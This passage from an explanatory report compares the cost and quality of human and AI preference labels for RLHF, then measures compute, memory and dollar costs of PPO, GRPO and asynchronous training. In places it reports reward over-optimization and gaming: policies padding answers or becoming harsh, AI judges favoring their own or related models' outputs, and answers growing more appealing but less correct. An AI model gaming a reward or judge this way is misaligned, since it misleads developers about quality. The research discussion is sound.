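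| Dubois and colleagues | 2023 | Pair of answers to a single instruction | $0.30 | $0.006 to $0.012 | Screened crowdworkers |
| Li and colleagues | 2024 | Pair of answers, Chinese or English | ¥6.3 (about $0.90) | ¥0.009 (about $0.001) | Three annotators |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | February 2025 | Pair of grade-school math answers | None of its own | $0.0011 | Not applicable |
| Liu and colleagues | 2025 | Pair from public datasets | $0.10 to $0.70 | $0.05 (assumed) | Trained annotators with search and AI tools |
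| Hakimi and colleagues | 2026 | One short comment | $0.083 | $0.001 | Crowdworkers and platform fee |
| Lambert | 2026 | Preference data, per prompt | $1 to $10 or more | Under $0.01 | Not itemized |

### Why human prices vary so much

Much of the variation in cost comes from how long each judgment takes. Hakimi and colleagues paid six people for a total of 26 hours, in which they made 8,150 judgments, or about one every 11 seconds. For Llama 2, at the other end of the range, Lambert's rough estimate of $8 million implies about $5.60 per comparison, or between $3.50 and $7 given the doubts about his correction. At AlpacaFarm's wage of $21 an hour, $5.60 pays for 16 minutes of work.

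That is over eight times the $0.67 for a pair of Reddit summaries. Meta's annotators had more to read, because they worked with whole conversations. At Google's rate per word, an average example would cost about $0.90 in Meta's first batch and $1.70 in its last. Length explains a factor of 2.5 at most, which leaves a factor of three or more. Part of that probably comes from the time annotators spent writing the prompts and rating how much better the chosen answer was.

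Checking labels also adds to their price. Having three people judge each pair, as Li and colleagues did, triples the wages. Screening candidates costs money even when they fail, and buyers who discard early batches pay more for each label they keep.

The company supplying the workers also charges a fee. Prolific, the platform Hakimi's group used, charged a third of the wages, and the researchers still had to write the instructions and test the workers themselves. A vendor that also recruits, trains and supervises the labelers presumably charges more, although none of these sources reports such a vendor's margin.

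Specialized subjects require more expensive annotators. Liu and colleagues found that annotators without expert knowledge could not judge some pairs, and considered language models with search tools the only practical alternative to paying experts. Lambert's upper figure of $10 or more is plausible for expert work, but a developer who needs only quick judgments of short answers can pay far less.

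### Costs outside the price per label

A price per label usually excludes the cost of generating the two answers being compared. That cost is the same whether a person or a model judges them, so including it would narrow the relative gap between human and AI labels. Liu and colleagues first tried generating new answers for the prompts they had collected, but found this too expensive at their scale and reused existing public pairs.

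Someone also has to design the labeling prompt. Lee and colleagues tried 11 prompts for summaries alone, testing them on 3,000 to 4,000 examples. At 2023 prices, running the full procedure on 3,500 examples would cost about $390. With a model priced like GPT-4o, it would cost about $35, so the researchers' time is now probably the larger cost.

Hakimi and colleagues excluded design costs from their comparison because they used the same guidelines for people and models. They had developed those guidelines through work with people. In an early trial with a single question, agreement among labelers was low, so the researchers split the task into two questions. The AI labeler, GPT-5.2, marked 30.2% of the comments as hostile when the prompt asked one question and 21.8% when it asked two, compared with 21.7% in the human-labeled test set.

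To detect an error like that, a developer has to check the AI labeler against human labels. Lee's group took its human labels from existing datasets, so it didn't have to buy them. The table shows what it would cost to label all 92,000 pairs in the full set of Reddit comparisons the group used if a developer also had to buy 3,500 human labels for checking, at $0.67 each.

| Labeler | 92,000 labels | 3,500 human labels for checking | Total | Saving over human labels |
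|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $61,640 | None | $61,640 | None |
| GPT-4, 2023 prices | $10,180 | $2,345 | $12,525 | 5-fold |
| GPT-4o, February 2025 price | $910 | $2,345 | $3,255 | 19-fold |

Checking reduces the saving with GPT-4o from 68-fold to 19-fold and makes human labels 72% of the total cost. Cheaper models can therefore reduce the total only a little further unless developers also check fewer labels. Human labels already made up most of the cost in Hakimi's project. Judging by the hours paid, about $250 of the $416 spent on human labeling went to the 1,200 comments used for development and testing. That $250 is nine times what GPT-5.2 cost for the whole collection.

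## Experiments that replace human labels with AI labels

AI labels cost a small fraction of what human labels do, but they save money only if the resulting model is about as good. The AI company Anthropic ran the first large test in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels identifying harmful answers.

### Written principles in place of harmlessness labels

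The human guidance on harm consisted of 16 written principles and a few worked examples. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

Training began with a model that had learned only to be helpful. The team gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, most of which a model had generated from human-written examples. The helpful model answered each prompt, then went through four rounds of criticizing its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewriting it. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers to produce the starting policy.

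The policy then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another language model judged the pair by one of the principles, and its probabilities for the two options became the label. This produced 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. Human labels for the same pairs would have cost about $122,000 at Google's list price of $0.67 each. The team mixed the AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train a single reward model, so people still supplied about 43% of the labels.

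When the labeling model wrote out its reasoning before choosing between answers, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on them gave extreme answers. Restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. Policies trained for too long became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers.

Crowdworkers who talked to the finished models judged those trained on AI labels to be more harmless than those trained on human harmlessness labels. However, the comparison was unfair to the human labels. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objection over an evasive one. The earlier labelers had only been asked to pick the more harmless answer, which rewarded evasion, so the models trained on their labels were marked down for behavior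 the labelers had encouraged. In addition, only the models trained on AI labels began from the rewritten answers.

The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an AI label is as good as a human one. It does show a saving that isn't included in the price per label. Anthropic's human labels became out of date once it decided that it no longer wanted evasive answers. A developer using AI labels can handle such a change by rewriting the principles and running the labeling again.

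### The same comparisons, labeled twice

Lee and colleagues at Google ran a better-controlled test. They took answer pairs that people had already labeled and had PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a policy, starting from the same much smaller PaLM 2 model. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue.

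Three people rated each item. For summaries and helpful dialogue, they ranked the models' answers. For harmless dialogue, they marked each answer as harmless or harmful, because many answers were equally safe. The table also gives the figures after a statistical correction for length, since both trained policies wrote longer answers than the SFT-only model.

| Task and measure | AI labels | Human labels | SFT only |
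|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, win rate against SFT | 71% | 73% | Not applicable |
| Same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% | Not applicable |
| Helpful dialogue, win rate against SFT | 63% | 64% | Not applicable |
| Same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% | Not applicable |
| Harmless dialogue, answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |
| Same, corrected for length | 91% | 78% | 64% |

In direct comparisons with the policy trained on human labels, raters preferred the policy trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Neither figure differs significantly from 50%, but a small loss in quality could have gone undetected. The evaluation used about 2,000 sets of answers in total. If 500 of them went into one comparison, sampling error alone would be about four percentage points either way.

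The equal results are surprising because the AI-labeled reward models were worse at predicting people's choices. On held-out human labels, they were right 74.2% of the time for summaries and 67.8% for helpful dialogue, compared with 79.3% and 76.0% for the human-labeled models. The human-labeled models had an advantage here, since their training labels came from the same source as the test labels. A reward model's accuracy on human labels also seems to be a poor predictor of how good the resulting policy will be. When Lee's group compared two labeling prompts, the one that gave the more accurate reward model led to the worse policy.

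A much weaker labeler also worked. PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which is the same size as the policy, agreed with human labels on only 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78.0% for the large labeler. Raters still preferred the policy trained with its labels to the SFT model 68% of the time. The large labeler's policy was preferred 71% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant, and both policies scored 59% after the correction for length.

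Adding AI labels to human ones did not help. A policy trained on both kinds beat the SFT model 71% of the time, while a policy trained on human labels alone beat it 74% of the time in the same evaluation. Raters liked the two policies equally.

### Where AI labels lost quality

Dubois and colleagues found that AI labels produced a worse model than human labels on more varied tasks. They started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and collected comparisons for 10,000 instructions, once from crowdworkers and once from GPT-4. People then compared each trained model's answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. The supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model won 44% of the comparisons, the model trained with GPT-4's labels won 50%, and the model trained with human labels won 55%. GPT-4's labels therefore produced about half the improvement that human labels did.

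Each win rate had a standard error of a little under two points, so the five-point gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The same pool of crowdworkers also provided the training labels and judged the results, which may have favored the model trained on their labels.

GPT-4's labels had matched the majority view of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, almost as often as another crowdworker's labels did (66%). A developer who had checked only this agreement rate beforehand would not have expected a loss.

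AI labels were more reliable for choosing between training methods. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, which include deliberate random errors, ranked methods in nearly the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.98). But models trained on those noisy labels were no better than the SFT model, winning 43% of the time. A developer could use cheap AI labels to pick a method and then buy human labels for the final run.

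Li and colleagues found that the quality of AI labels depended heavily on the task. Their labeler, gpt-3.5-turbo, agreed with human checkers on 78% of pairs for open questions, but on only 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would be right half the time. It tended to favor detailed answers in an attractive style even when they were wrong.

Training on these labels made answers more appealing but less correct. On 240 prompts, reviewers compared the model's answers from before and after training, and separately marked whether each answer was acceptable, meaning honest, harmless and helpful. The trained model had a 58% preference score against the original, yet the share of acceptable answers fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. When one user asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the original model gave only that line, while the trained model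 added a long commentary that misdescribed the poem.

The team improved the labels by using the known answers to the mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The labeler first checked whether each response reached the right result. Correct responses automatically ranked above wrong ones, and the labeler compared reasoning only between correct responses. Pairs of wrong responses counted as ties and had no effect on training. Label accuracy rose to 80% for mathematics and 82% for multiple choice, while the cost per prompt rose from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35, not counting the cost of writing the known answers.

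With the repaired labels, 65.0% of answers were acceptable, and the preference score stayed at 57%. There were 240 prompts, so the original fall was 11 answers and the final improvement was five. These differences are weak evidence on their own, but automatic benchmarks support them. After 360 training steps, the average score on four tests had dropped from 47.3 to 39.4 with the original labels and had not changed with the repaired ones.

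Better mathematics labels did not improve the policy's answers to mathematics prompts. The share of acceptable answers stayed at 25% after both kinds of training. Repairing the labels seems mainly to have stopped the policy from getting worse elsewhere. Li's team did not train a policy on human labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage human labels would have prevented.

For the many tasks that have no answer key, a labeler can look for evidence instead. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested AI labelers with tools for checking long factual answers, mathematics and code. The tools improved the labels in many cases but not all, and small changes, such as rewording the prompt, also had a noticeable effect.

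### Learning from feedback or copying a stronger model

AI feedback usually involves more than one AI model, which makes its benefit hard to attribute. A developer fine-tunes a small model on answers written by one model, then trains it further on comparisons made by another. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that GPT-3.5 often wrote the answers, while the much stronger GPT-4 made the comparisons. The improvement from the further training could come from GPT-4's judgments, or GPT-3.5's answers might have been poor to begin with.

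Researchers trained several open models on a fixed set of prompts in different ways. Some models learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and then from GPT-4's comparisons of answers to the other 90%. Others only imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. For most models, adding GPT-4's comparisons raised the win rate by more than ten points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone. But imitating GPT-4 alone did as well or better every time. When GPT-4 both wrote the initial answers and judged the comparisons, training on the comparisons added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4.

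A simple simulation suggests why. It has 100 possible answers, and the teacher's typical answer is better than 80% of them, while the student's is better than only 40%. Comparisons between the student's own answers can teach it which are better, but the student rarely produces an answer as good as the teacher's, so the labels can rarely reward one. Imitating the teacher gives the student those answers directly. Imitation won even though each method had 500,000 examples or comparisons to learn from.

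The argument also weakens the economic case for AI comparisons. People find it easier to judge an answer than to write one, but a model has to read the prompt and both answers before judging, which Sharma and colleagues pointed out can take more computing than writing a new answer. Which kind of data costs more depends on the task. In Raghavendra's work on grade-school mathematics, a written example cost more than a comparison.

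Imitation requires a stronger model, which a developer at the frontier doesn't have. In Google's run with a labeler the same size as the policy, the policy still improved. In a related Google experiment, a model improved by scoring its own answers directly. AI feedback can therefore do more than pass on a stronger model's abilities, but a developer who has access to such a model should test simple imitation first.

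### Why more labels cannot remove bias

A common rule of thumb is that AI labels are less noisy than human labels but more biased. Noise means errors in different directions, such as when a tired labeler clicks the wrong button, and bias means errors in the same direction, such as when a labeler consistently favors longer answers.

The difference matters because averaging removes only noise. Imagine many pairs in which one answer is short and correct and the other is long and contains a mistake. Suppose people in general prefer the short answer 60% of the time, and we want to estimate that figure from $n$ labels. The typical error is

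$$\text{error} = \sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

where $b$ is the bias and $s$ is the spread of individual labels. Human labels in this example have no bias and a spread of 0.49, as yes-or-no choices split 60 to 40 do. The AI labeler gives probabilities with a spread of only 0.20, but it likes long answers, so on average it gives the short one 48%. Its bias is 12 percentage points.

| Number of labels | Typical error, human labels | Typical error, AI labels |
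|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 points | 13.6 points |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 12.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 12.0 points |

With ten labels, the AI labeler gives a better estimate than people do, but from about 14 labels onward, people give the better estimate. AI labels are cheaper, so a developer can buy many more of them, but in this example 10,000 are hardly better than 100, and the extra labels only make the wrong result more certain. A reward model trained on them would score the long, mistaken answer slightly higher, because the AI labeler prefers the other answer only 48% of the time. Reinforcement learning would then push the policy toward long, mistaken answers.

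AI labels have generally been more consistent than human labels. In AlpacaFarm, a crowdworker's label differed from the majority of three others about 35% of the time, compared with 10% for repeated labels from GPT-4. *TaP* (2025) found that, on 300 pairs, people agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time and different AI labelers more than 90% of the time. The models may agree because they are right, but they may also share the same biases, in which case taking a vote among several models would remove little of the error.

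AI labels still contain some noise. A model can give different scores when it judges the same answer repeatedly, and *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of queries among answers whose scores vary by different amounts. Labels also depend on how the question is asked. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared rating each answer separately with choosing between answers, and found that the ratings contradicted the choice in 60% of comparisons, for both people and AI.

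Human labels are also biased. In Dubois and colleagues' project, both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred longer answers. Answers averaged 278 characters before preference training, and 570 when a reward model picked the best of 16. In the Google experiment, correcting for length lowered the summary win rates of the policies trained on AI labels and on human labels by 12 points each. Length bias therefore remains when AI labels replace human ones, though it doesn't necessarily get worse.

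### Grading with an AI judge

Bias in the labeler is easier to detect when people grade the final model. Google, Anthropic, Tencent and the AlpacaFarm team all used human raters for their main comparisons or checks. Many other studies use a language model as the grader, which costs less but may share the labeler's biases. If both rate long answers higher, a policy that has learned to pad its answers will appear to have improved.

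AlpacaFarm shows that using an AI judge can conceal a decline in performance. When humans supplied the labels and judged the outputs, win rates rose as training increased the reward-model score, then fell because of over-optimization. When GPT-4 did both, win rates did not fall. A developer relying on the GPT-4 results would have trained for too long.

Models may also favor their own writing, a bias called self-preference. AlpacaFarm's simulated judges, which all ran on OpenAI models, gave GPT-4 a win rate of 79% and ChatGPT 61%, while people gave them 70% and 53%. These higher win rates are consistent with self-preference, but the same judges gave an older OpenAI model, Davinci001, a win rate eight points lower than people did. The judges may instead have favored the newer models' style or drawn sharper distinctions than people did.

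A judge can favor related models as well as itself. In what researchers call preference leakage, the judge belongs to the same family as the model that supplied the training data, so it favors the trained model for reflecting preferences they share. Using a judge with a different name is not enough to avoid this if the judge and the model that supplied the data come from the same company or learned from the same data.

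Sharma and colleagues deliberately used one model as both labeler and judge. They expected this to favor AI feedback, because the policy was trained on the judge's preferences. Imitation still matched or beat AI feedback, which makes their result more convincing. However, a judge that prefers its own writing would also favor a model trained to imitate it, so human ratings would have been a better test.

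### Sending the hard comparisons to people

If AI labels are good on easy pairs and poor on hard ones, a developer can avoid most human labeling by finding the hard pairs and having people label only those. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to find them.

GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the developer trains a reward model on the result. The reward model then scores both answers in each pair. A large gap in favor of GPT-4o's chosen answer suggests that the label fits the general pattern, a small gap suggests a hard case, and a strongly negative gap suggests a mistake. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative gaps and sends the pairs with the next-lowest gaps to people. It then trains a new reward model on the confident AI labels and the human ones, counting each human label four times so that the far more numerous AI labels don't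 dominate the training. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole set.

The team tested this on Anthropic's dialogues and OpenAI's Reddit summaries, using human labels for 6% of the dialogue pairs and 7% of the summary pairs. At $0.67 per label, the dialogues' human labels, about 9,700 in all, would cost $6,500, compared with $108,000 for labeling all 161,000 pairs. Repeatedly training reward models takes some additional computing. The table shows the share of prompts on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each trained model to the SFT model.

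| Training labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels on hard pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after correction by a model | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, as people gave them | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The targeted method performed better than full human labeling on both tasks, and much better than assigning the same number of human labels at random. This may explain why Google's mixture of human and AI labels brought no benefit, since it did not direct the human labels to the pairs that the AI labeler was likely to get wrong.

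The last two rows complicate the result. Xu and colleagues took the answers for the hard pairs from the existing human labels, after cleaning them, instead of hiring people to label those pairs. To clean the labels, they trained a reward model on all of them and reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% for dialogue and 20% for summaries. The "human" answers used for 6% of the pairs therefore depended on a model trained on the human labels for all the pairs. A developer who starts without any human labels couldn't clean them this way, and real labelers would make more mistakes on hard pairs. The team argues that people with less to label would make fewer errors, but the experiment did not test this.

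GPT-4o's labels also compare better with the original, uncleaned human labels. Used alone, they came within 1.8 points of those labels for dialogue and 0.2 points for summaries. With 4,000 test prompts per task, either gap could be due to chance. That fits Google's finding of no significant difference, although the judge here was an AI model. Cleaning the human labels raised the dialogue win rate by almost five points, which suggests that noise in them lowers quality. Google also used Anthropic's dialogues, so such noise may be one reason its human labels did worse than AI labels on harmlessness.

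Another approach is to estimate the AI labeler's bias and subtract it. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) models each AI label as the human preference plus a deviation specific to that judge, and uses a limited number of human labels to separate the two. If the longer answer is also the more accurate one in every pair, the labels can't show whether the judge favors accuracy or length. The method therefore looks for pairs on which the two explanations predict different labels. In tests with 17 AI judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, it cut the estimated loss in policy quality by 29.1% on average compared with a similar selection method. That loss is a calculated proxy for the quality of a trained model, so it is weaker evidence than a human win rate.

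Sending hard cases to people works only if people can judge them, and annotators without expert knowledge could not judge some of the pairs that Liu and colleagues collected. Lee and colleagues advise extreme caution with AI labels where mistakes can seriously harm someone, as in medicine, law and employment. In such fields, they still regard trained human experts who follow strict rules as the gold standard.

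## Measurements of the reinforcement-learning stage and how its cost was cut

Labels from a language model can easily cost less than a reinforcement-learning run like the one in Stiennon's project, which took 320 GPU-days. Developers have reduced the cost of such runs mainly by keeping fewer models in memory and reducing GPU idle time.

### The six jobs in a PPO step

*HetRL* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a PPO step into six jobs, one for each of the four models and two for updating the policy and the critic.

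The amount of arithmetic per token depends mostly on the model's number of parameters, $N$. Running one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or $2N$ operations. An update also works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about another $4N$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives the total, $6N$, as a rule of thumb. It leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

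| Job | Operations per token | For 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Generate answers (policy) | $2N$ | 14 billion |
| Score them (reward model) | $2N$ | 14 billion |
| Run the reference model | $2N$ | 14 billion |
| Run the critic | $2N$ | 14 billion |
| Update the policy | $6N$ | 42 billion |
| Update the critic | $6N$ | 42 billion |
| Total | $20N$ | 140 billion |

If all four models are the same size, generation accounts for 10% of the operations and the two updates for 60%. The updates' share is higher when PPO trains on each batch of answers more than once. A sample configuration in Roitman's book makes four passes over each batch, which raises the total to $56N$ and the updates' share to 86%.

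### Why generation takes so long

Generation often takes a far larger share of the time than of the arithmetic, because the policy has to produce one token before it can start on the next. The other five jobs work on finished answers, so they can process all of an answer's tokens at once.

To generate each token, the GPU reads all of the policy's weights from memory. A 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. An A100 reads about 2,000 GB per second, so one pass over the weights takes about 7 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token would take 0.045 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. When the GPU generates one answer at a time, its arithmetic units are therefore idle over 99% of the time.

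Generating many answers together helps, because one pass over the weights then produces a token for each of them. On these figures, a GPU could work on about 150 answers before arithmetic took as long as reading the weights. But each answer also needs a cache of intermediate results, which saves the model from reprocessing earlier tokens. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) give its size as

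$$2 \times \text{tokens} \times \text{layers} \times \text{width}$$

numbers per answer. Llama 7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so an 800-token sequence needs 0.42 GB and 150 of them need 63 GB. Together with the weights, that nearly fills an 80 GB GPU and leaves no room for the other models. Saving memory can therefore also make generation faster.

In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) timed a memory-saving version of PPO on Llama 7B, with sequences of 800 tokens and one answer at a time on each GPU. Generation and the three scoring jobs took 17.23 seconds per answer, or 92% of the time, although they make up only 40% of the operations in the table. The updates took 1.52 seconds. If the policy wrote half of the 800 tokens, reading its weights would account for only about 2.8 of the 17 seconds. Much of the rest was probably overhead that better software could remove.

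### Memory for four models

A model in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter. The weights take 2 bytes and the gradients, which record how each weight should change, take another 2. The remaining 12 hold a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages that Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps for each one. A frozen model needs only its weights, at 2 bytes per parameter. For a 7-billion-parameter policy and three other models of the same size, the total in gigabytes is

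$$\underbrace{2 \times 7 \times 16}_{\text{policy, critic}} + \underbrace{2 \times 7 \times 2}_{\text{reward, reference}} = 224 + 28 = 252$$

This is more than three 80 GB GPUs can hold, even before counting the caches and the activations (the intermediate results that the backward pass needs). Leaving out the precise copy of the weights would save 4 bytes per parameter. But according to Roitman, PPO runs without that copy reliably collapse after 100 to 500 steps, because 2-byte numbers are too coarse to register the small updates.

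Santacroce's group estimated that full PPO on Llama 7B would need about 220 GB on each of eight GPUs, including 101 GB for activations, so the figure is not directly comparable to 252 GB. The group's software divided the optimizer's 12 bytes per parameter among the GPUs and kept everything else on each one. Under the same division, the calculation above gives 105 GB per GPU for the models, close to the group's 112 GB. An A100 has at most 80 GB, so the group could not measure full PPO on Llama 7B directly and instead scaled up its measurement of a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

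### Sharing weights between models

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the memory needed for training by freezing a model's weights and training a small addition to them, called an adapter. A weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 128, the setting Santacroce's group used, LoRA trains one matrix of 4,096 by 128 and another of 128 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. The two small matrices together have about 1 million entries, and only these need gradients and optimizer data.

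LoRA also makes a separate reference model unnecessary, because turning off the policy's adapter recovers the reference model. Likewise, the critic starts as a copy of the reward model, so turning off its adapter recovers the reward model. The group's method, Hydra-PPO, first fine-tunes a single model both to write answers and to score them, then adds one adapter for the policy and one for the critic. The policy, reference model, critic and reward model then all share one set of base weights.

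| Method | Base models in memory | Answers per GPU at a time | Memory per GPU | Generation and scoring, per answer | Updates, per answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPO | 4 | 1 | 220 GB (estimated) | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| PPO with LoRA | 4 | 1 | 68.0 GB | 17.23 s | 1.52 s | 18.75 s |
| Hydra-PPO | 1 | 4 | 71.1 GB | 4.88 s | 1.59 s | 6.47 s |

Hydra-PPO cut the time per answer by 65%. The memory it freed allowed each GPU to process four answers at a time, which made generation and scoring 3.5 times faster. Updates took slightly longer per answer.

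Hydra-PPO's effect on quality depended on model size. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with those of all the others. At 7 billion parameters, Hydra-PPO had an average win rate of 55.5%, compared with 50.7% for PPO with LoRA and 48.6% for the SFT model. At 1.3 billion parameters, PPO with LoRA did better than Hydra-PPO, with 56.6% compared with 52.3%. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that a small model has too little capacity to write and score answers with the same weights.

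A version with a single adapter for both policy and critic took only 5.01 seconds per answer, but its win rate at 7 billion parameters was 46.5%, lower than the SFT model's. The group did not train anything with full PPO because of the "extreme cost", so these results don't show whether LoRA itself lowers quality.

### Dropping the critic

Removing the critic saves 8 of the 20 operations per parameter and 112 of the 252 GB of memory. Several methods replace the critic's predictions with a baseline taken from other answers to the same prompt.

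The best known is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It generates a group of answers to each prompt and computes an advantage for each answer, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R3L*, give the formula as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose four answers score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.61, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training makes the first answer likelier and the last two less likely.

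RLOO compares each answer's score with the average score of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. In the example, the first answer's advantage is 2.0 minus 0.67, or 1.33. ReMax generates one extra answer by choosing the most likely token at every step and uses that answer's score as the baseline.

A group average is a cruder baseline than a critic. When all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the computing used to produce them. Shi and colleagues point out that this happens on hard tasks, where every attempt may fail. In preference training, dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise in the reward model. Scores of 1.02, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.99 give exactly the same advantages as the more widely spaced scores in the example. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a mistake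 at the end lowers the advantage of the correct steps before it.

GRPO can reduce training time much less than it reduces arithmetic, because it still has to generate answers token by token. In Santacroce's timings for PPO with LoRA, both updates together took only 8% of the time. The freed memory probably matters more. Besta and colleagues attribute GRPO's popularity for training reasoning models largely to its lower memory use and simpler large-scale generation.

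*Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) gives measurements for GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using eight H200 GPUs and 16 answers per prompt. The system processed about seven answers per second, and memory use peaked at 88.9 GiB per GPU. The full run would take about 152 GPU-hours, an estimate scaled up from 100 training steps. The figures for five related methods ranged from 136 to 158 GPU-hours, so the choice of formula made little difference to GPU time.

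The comparison of six methods did not include PPO, so it can't show whether removing the critic affects quality. Besta and colleagues argue that a critic makes updates steadier and assigns credit to individual tokens more accurately, and some developers of reasoning models have gone back to using one. In preference training, how much quality is lost by dropping the critic may well depend on group size and the reward model's reliability.

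### Faster generation and better placement

Programs that train models usually generate text slowly. According to Lambert, popular open-source tools therefore pass generation to a separate program such as vLLM, and use a library such as Ray to move work between generation and training. vLLM stores the caches in small blocks, which wastes less memory and lets a GPU work on more answers at once.

Packages such as DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF and verl (the software from HybridFlow) coordinate the six jobs by assigning them to GPUs and splitting each model across GPUs. The best arrangement differs from job to job, because memory speed limits generation while arithmetic speed limits the updates. Roitman therefore advises against using H100s for generation, where the older A100 produces about as many tokens per dollar.

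He and colleagues built a scheduler on top of verl that searches for a good way to arrange the work across a mixture of GPU types and network connections. Its throughput was 3.17 times that of existing systems on average, and 9.17 times at best. Those systems were designed for identical GPUs with fast connections, so the comparison put them at a disadvantage. The result shows that developers can make good use of older or scattered GPUs, but it doesn't imply a threefold saving on an ordinary cluster.

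*OPPO* (2025) reduces waiting in two ways. The reward model and other models start processing an answer while the policy is still generating it, and the system defers the few very long answers to a later step so that they don't hold up the batch. Together these changes made PPO up to 2.8 times faster and more than doubled GPU utilization.

Moving jobs between GPUs should not affect the quality of the trained model, because the calculations stay the same. Starting to process answers early should not affect it either. Postponing long answers could affect it, because the policy changes between starting to write them and training on them.

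### Generating and training at the same time

Ordinary PPO alternates between generating answers with the latest policy and training on them. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed doing both at once, so that the policy trains on answers from a slightly older version of itself. If one group of GPUs takes 60 seconds to generate a batch and another takes 40 seconds to train on it, a step takes 100 seconds in sequence but 60 in parallel. Running them in parallel requires extra memory for a second copy of the policy.

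With this approach, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions 40% faster than in a synchronous run, with the same final performance. Larger policies were more robust to old answers, and online DPO, which applies DPO's loss to newly generated answers, was the most robust of the algorithms they tested. Performance fell when they tried to reduce computation further.

Old answers cause trouble because the policy's probabilities have changed since it wrote them. A common correction weights each answer by how much likelier it is now than when the older policy generated it. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens and each has become 1% likelier. The whole answer is then $1.01^{500} \approx 145$ times likelier, and without a limit on the weights it would count 145 times as much as an unchanged one. If the other 99 answers in the batch have a weight of 1, the effective sample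 size is

$$\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{(99 + 145)^2}{99 + 145^2} \approx 2.8$$

A hundred answers then give about as reliable an update as three. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a collapse in the effective sample size reliably predicts erratic updates in GRPO and in REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. Their method takes smaller steps when the effective sample size falls. It kept training stable even when the answers came from a policy 128 steps old.

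Several other groups found little or no loss from shorter delays. *LlamaRL* (2025) describes the effect of old answers as negligible once training corrects for them. *Part II* (2025), a paper on the training system ROLL Flash, found that asynchronous training of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly better than synchronous training on two mathematics tests and slightly worse on a third. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), a method designed to train on old answers matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming while needing fewer samples.

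Mathematics and programming are favorable cases, because a program can check whether an answer is right. Preference training relies on a reward model, which can be over-optimized, and the evidence here is more mixed. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) reports preference fine-tuning about five times faster than a speed-optimized asynchronous version of DPO. It also cites a concurrent finding that older data can lower win rates or push the policy further from the reference model. Delays of a few steps seem to do little harm so far, but a developer who allows longer ones should check the results with human raters.

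### What a run costs in dollars

Roitman's book works through the cost of a PPO run for a 70-billion-parameter model, using cloud prices from 2024 and 2025. The run has 10,000 steps of 45 seconds each, or 125 hours, on 64 A100s at $1.20 per GPU-hour:

$$125 \times 64 \times \$1.20 = \$9{,}600$$

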